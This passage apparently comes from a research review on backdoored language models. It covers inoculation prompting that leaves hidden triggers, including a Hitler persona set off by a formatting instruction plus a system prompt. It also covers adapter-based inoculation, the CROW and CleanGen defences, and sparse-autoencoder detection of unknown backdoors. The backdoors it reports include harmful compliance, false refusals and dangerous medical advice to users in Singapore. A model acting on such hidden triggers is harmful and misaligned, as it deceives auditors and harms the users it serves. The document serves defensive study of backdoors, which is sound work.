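Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour during training, produced stranger triggers. One experiment used 90 questions and answers mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 answers matches a fact about Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner being his favourite composer, and each question contains the same formatting instruction. Betley, Cocola and colleagues had found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data answers as Hitler when a prompt contains the formatting instruction and behaves normally otherwise. The model memorized the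 trigger but inferred the persona, since no single answer identifies Hitler.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then gave each trained model the formatting instruction and asked for its name. Without inoculation, 31% of answers included Hitler. With inoculation, seven of ten models gave such answers at most 1% of the time when there was no system prompt. But when the researchers restored the system prompt from training, nearly all the answers included Hitler.

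Other system prompts also brought the persona back. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. Even a prompt that forbade unexpected characters could activate the persona. None of these prompts activated it without the formatting instruction, so the backdoor now had a two-part trigger. An auditor who discovered the formatting instruction but tried it without a system prompt would have concluded that most of the models were safe.

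These extra triggers were not in the training data, but the model doesn't seem to have inferred them the way it would infer Neptune. A model that understood the original prompt as permission to play a strange character should not respond the same way to a prompt that forbids it. Overlap in wording explains the result better, so these triggers are more like the partial triggers that activated Bullwinkel and colleagues' sleeper agents. The effect also depended on the wording of the inoculation prompt. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every training run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

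In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model later misbehaved when told that it was a truth-seeking AI. The unmodified model and a model trained on secure code did not. Both prompts begin "You are a" and then describe a kind of AI, though Dubiński and colleagues say the new prompt bears no resemblance to the one from training.

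Training the model on its own answers reduced the problem in one test. GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia wrongly under an inoculation prompt, from either its own answers or another model's. With that prompt present, it gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of the standard questions after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned replies under a benign prompt of similar wording or one with the opposite meaning. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved substantially in a related test, but Qwen3-32B did not.

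### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché and colleagues tried to prevent these triggers by replacing the inoculation prompt with an adapter. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on data that shows only the undesired behaviour.
2. Attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real task data, which contains both desired and undesired behaviour.
3. Remove the first adapter and deploy the model with only the second.

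During the second step, the frozen adapter already produces the bad behaviour, so training pushes the new one less towards learning it. An inoculation prompt works in a similar way, but a user may later write something like it, whereas nobody can reproduce the frozen adapter by typing a prompt. If the model learns to misbehave only when the adapter is attached, it won't do so at deployment, because the adapter is absent.

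Riché and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used six categories of system prompt and collected 1,920 answers to 48 questions for each prompt. Two categories served as baselines: no system prompt, and an irrelevant one, such as a prompt about an astronomer. The other four are categories that might activate a leftover backdoor:

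- prompts with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt but different content;
- prompts that negate it;
- harmless prompts that share its keywords, such as a remark about good and evil;
- prompts that give the model a role related to the training data, such as helping customers in a sports shop.

Models trained with inoculation prompts showed the undesired behaviour under all four categories. With the basic adapter, Riché and colleagues found no new backdoor in any setting. They saw one small increase under keyword prompts, but it also occurred in the model before training.

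They also tested two variants with gates, small trained components that weaken the frozen adapter on some inputs. The gates helped the model keep more of the desired behaviour, but one variant had weak backdoors in one setting and the other had clear backdoors in two settings. Perhaps the new adapter had to learn some of the bad behaviour itself wherever the gate weakened the frozen one. Even these backdoors were much weaker than those from inoculation prompts.

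A handwritten list of prompts can miss a backdoor, so Riché and colleagues added an automated search with Petri, a tool that uses one language model to probe another. Petri ran 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The researchers kept the 50 most harmful user prompts for each model, pooled them, and tested every model on all the pooled prompts. On these prompts, models trained with the basic adapter or the first gated variant showed no significant increase in misbehaviour over the model before training.

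Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. One reason to agree is that the pool contained only user prompts, while all the triggers in their handwritten test were system prompts. A search limited to user prompts could easily miss a backdoor triggered by a system prompt.

The basic adapter preserves less of the desired behaviour than inoculation prompting does. Across nine settings, the confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much better the adapters are overall. The method only prevents a fault during training, so it can't help a defender who receives a finished model.

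### Strings and topics under the same defences

An inferred trigger will often depend on the prompt's meaning, so it would help to know whether such triggers are harder to remove than strings. Das and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat, using backdoors that make the model hostile or favourable towards abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. In two of the five attacks, the prompt has to be about the topic and contain trigger words, such as "honestly" or "truck". In the other three, the topic alone activates the backdoor.

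They applied two defences that are not given the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that backdoors disturb this progression. CleanGen runs a clean reference model alongside the suspect model. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the reference model's choice.

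GPT-5-nano rated how hostile the replies were, and Das and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over three topics and four proportions of poisoned data for the simplest form of the hostile backdoors. The unmodified model scored 0.13 for hostility and 0.46 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Attack | Trigger | Hostility before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
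|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several words in different parts of the prompt | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words given a shared internal representation | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Direct preference optimization | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Das and colleagues expected topic backdoors to be harder to remove than string backdoors, because a topic's signal is spread over the whole prompt. The results support this only for VPI, which CROW did not weaken at all. CROW reduced the other two topic backdoors to about the same level as the string backdoors. GPT-4 wrote the biased replies in VPI's training data, while the other two used replies from Llama itself, so the source of the replies may matter more than the kind of trigger.

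The contrast is clearer in the individual results for OpenAI. When all the training examples were poisoned, CROW reduced the hostility from supervised fine-tuning from 0.58 to 0.10, but the hostility from VPI rose from 0.49 to 0.58. However, a model trained only on poisoned examples, with no ordinary replies, could have become hostile about everything, which wouldn't be a backdoor in the usual sense. The hostility scores come only from prompts on the chosen topics, so they can't show whether this happened.

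Judging by MMLU scores, CROW also damaged the models with the two other topic backdoors more than those with string backdoors. For preference optimization, some of the loss came from the attack, which had already lowered the average to 0.36.

CleanGen brought hostility close to its original level under every attack and had little effect on MMLU scores. But its reference was the exact model the attacker had started from, which is the best case for the method. Running two models also doubles the memory needed. A defender could use CleanGen on the planet model without knowing the rule, but it might not help. An eight-sentence answer consists of ordinary words, and the base model could assign each of them about the same probability as the suspect model does.

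The comparison provides little evidence about favourable backdoors because they barely worked. Llama's replies on these topics were already mild, and the best attack lowered hostility only from 0.13 to 0.10.

### From known backdoors to unknown ones

A defender who can't produce the trigger might build a detector from other backdoors and hope that it carries over. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They ran a backdoored model and its clean base on the same triggered prompts and measured how much each feature changed on average:

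$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{backdoored},\,i} - z_{\text{clean},\,i}\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten largest changes for at least two of three backdoors. The three backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse to work without a password, or print a threatening sentence.

Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. Suppressing the best feature for each reduced attack success by 100% for a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, 81% for one that made it give dangerous medical advice to users in Singapore, and 96% for one that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. The reduction was only 42% for a version of the sentiment backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights.

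These figures come from choosing the best of five features for each backdoor. The feature that removed all the false refusals had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure which feature worked, so they would have to suppress several and accept any side effects.

They also used the direction from one backdoor's defection probe to steer models with other backdoors. Pushing activations along that direction produced the target behaviour on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for the Singapore backdoor and both sentiment backdoors. Pushing the other way removed only 1% to 4% of the behaviour for the sentiment and refusal backdoors, and 38% for the Singapore backdoor. The direction seems to represent a general tendency to misbehave that a backdoor can use but does not depend on.

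For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor. They report that it separated triggered from clean prompts in models with unfamiliar backdoors better than classifiers based on raw activations or weight differences did. This may be the most promising activation method for a trigger the model inferred, because the defender can learn the features from backdoors planted for the purpose. But in each test the attacker had planted both the target behaviour and the trigger, which was usually a set phrase such as a year, a country or a password.

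### No test found on a wholly absent trigger

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no test of probes, latent adversarial training, trigger reconstruction or weight comparison on a trigger wholly absent from the training data, though they may have missed one. In the nearest tests of activation methods, the training data contained the trigger condition. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used biographies of software engineers. Haselhorst and colleagues found prompts near a semantic trigger without activating it, but their models had been trained on triggered examples. The evidence on self-reports is no closer to such a test, because the German-cities model inferred a behaviour but has no known trigger.

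The gap extends beyond language models. *Lilith* (2026), which studies backdoors that respond to triggers unseen in training, reports that earlier research tested known triggers after changing their size or opacity. It remains unclear what makes a backdoored model respond to a broader range of triggers.

Researchers could start with existing models. Wang and Mannby's broad model responds to five kinds of cue that were not in its training data, so a defection probe or the weight-difference monitor could be run on prompts with those cues and the results compared with those for the nine trained kinds. If a method worked on the trained cues but failed on the new ones, it would probably be relying on details of the training prompts. A control model trained on the same prompts, but always with secure code, would show whether the method had detected the backdoor or only the subject of multi-agent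 systems.

A good result there would not show whether a detector works in the Neptune case, where the reply is new as well as the cue. The new cues in that test produce the same flawed code as the old ones, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the internal state that precedes that code. To test the Neptune case, an experimenter would have to train a model on part of a pattern, confirm that it extends the pattern to conditions and replies missing from the training data, and withhold those missing cases from the detector's designers.
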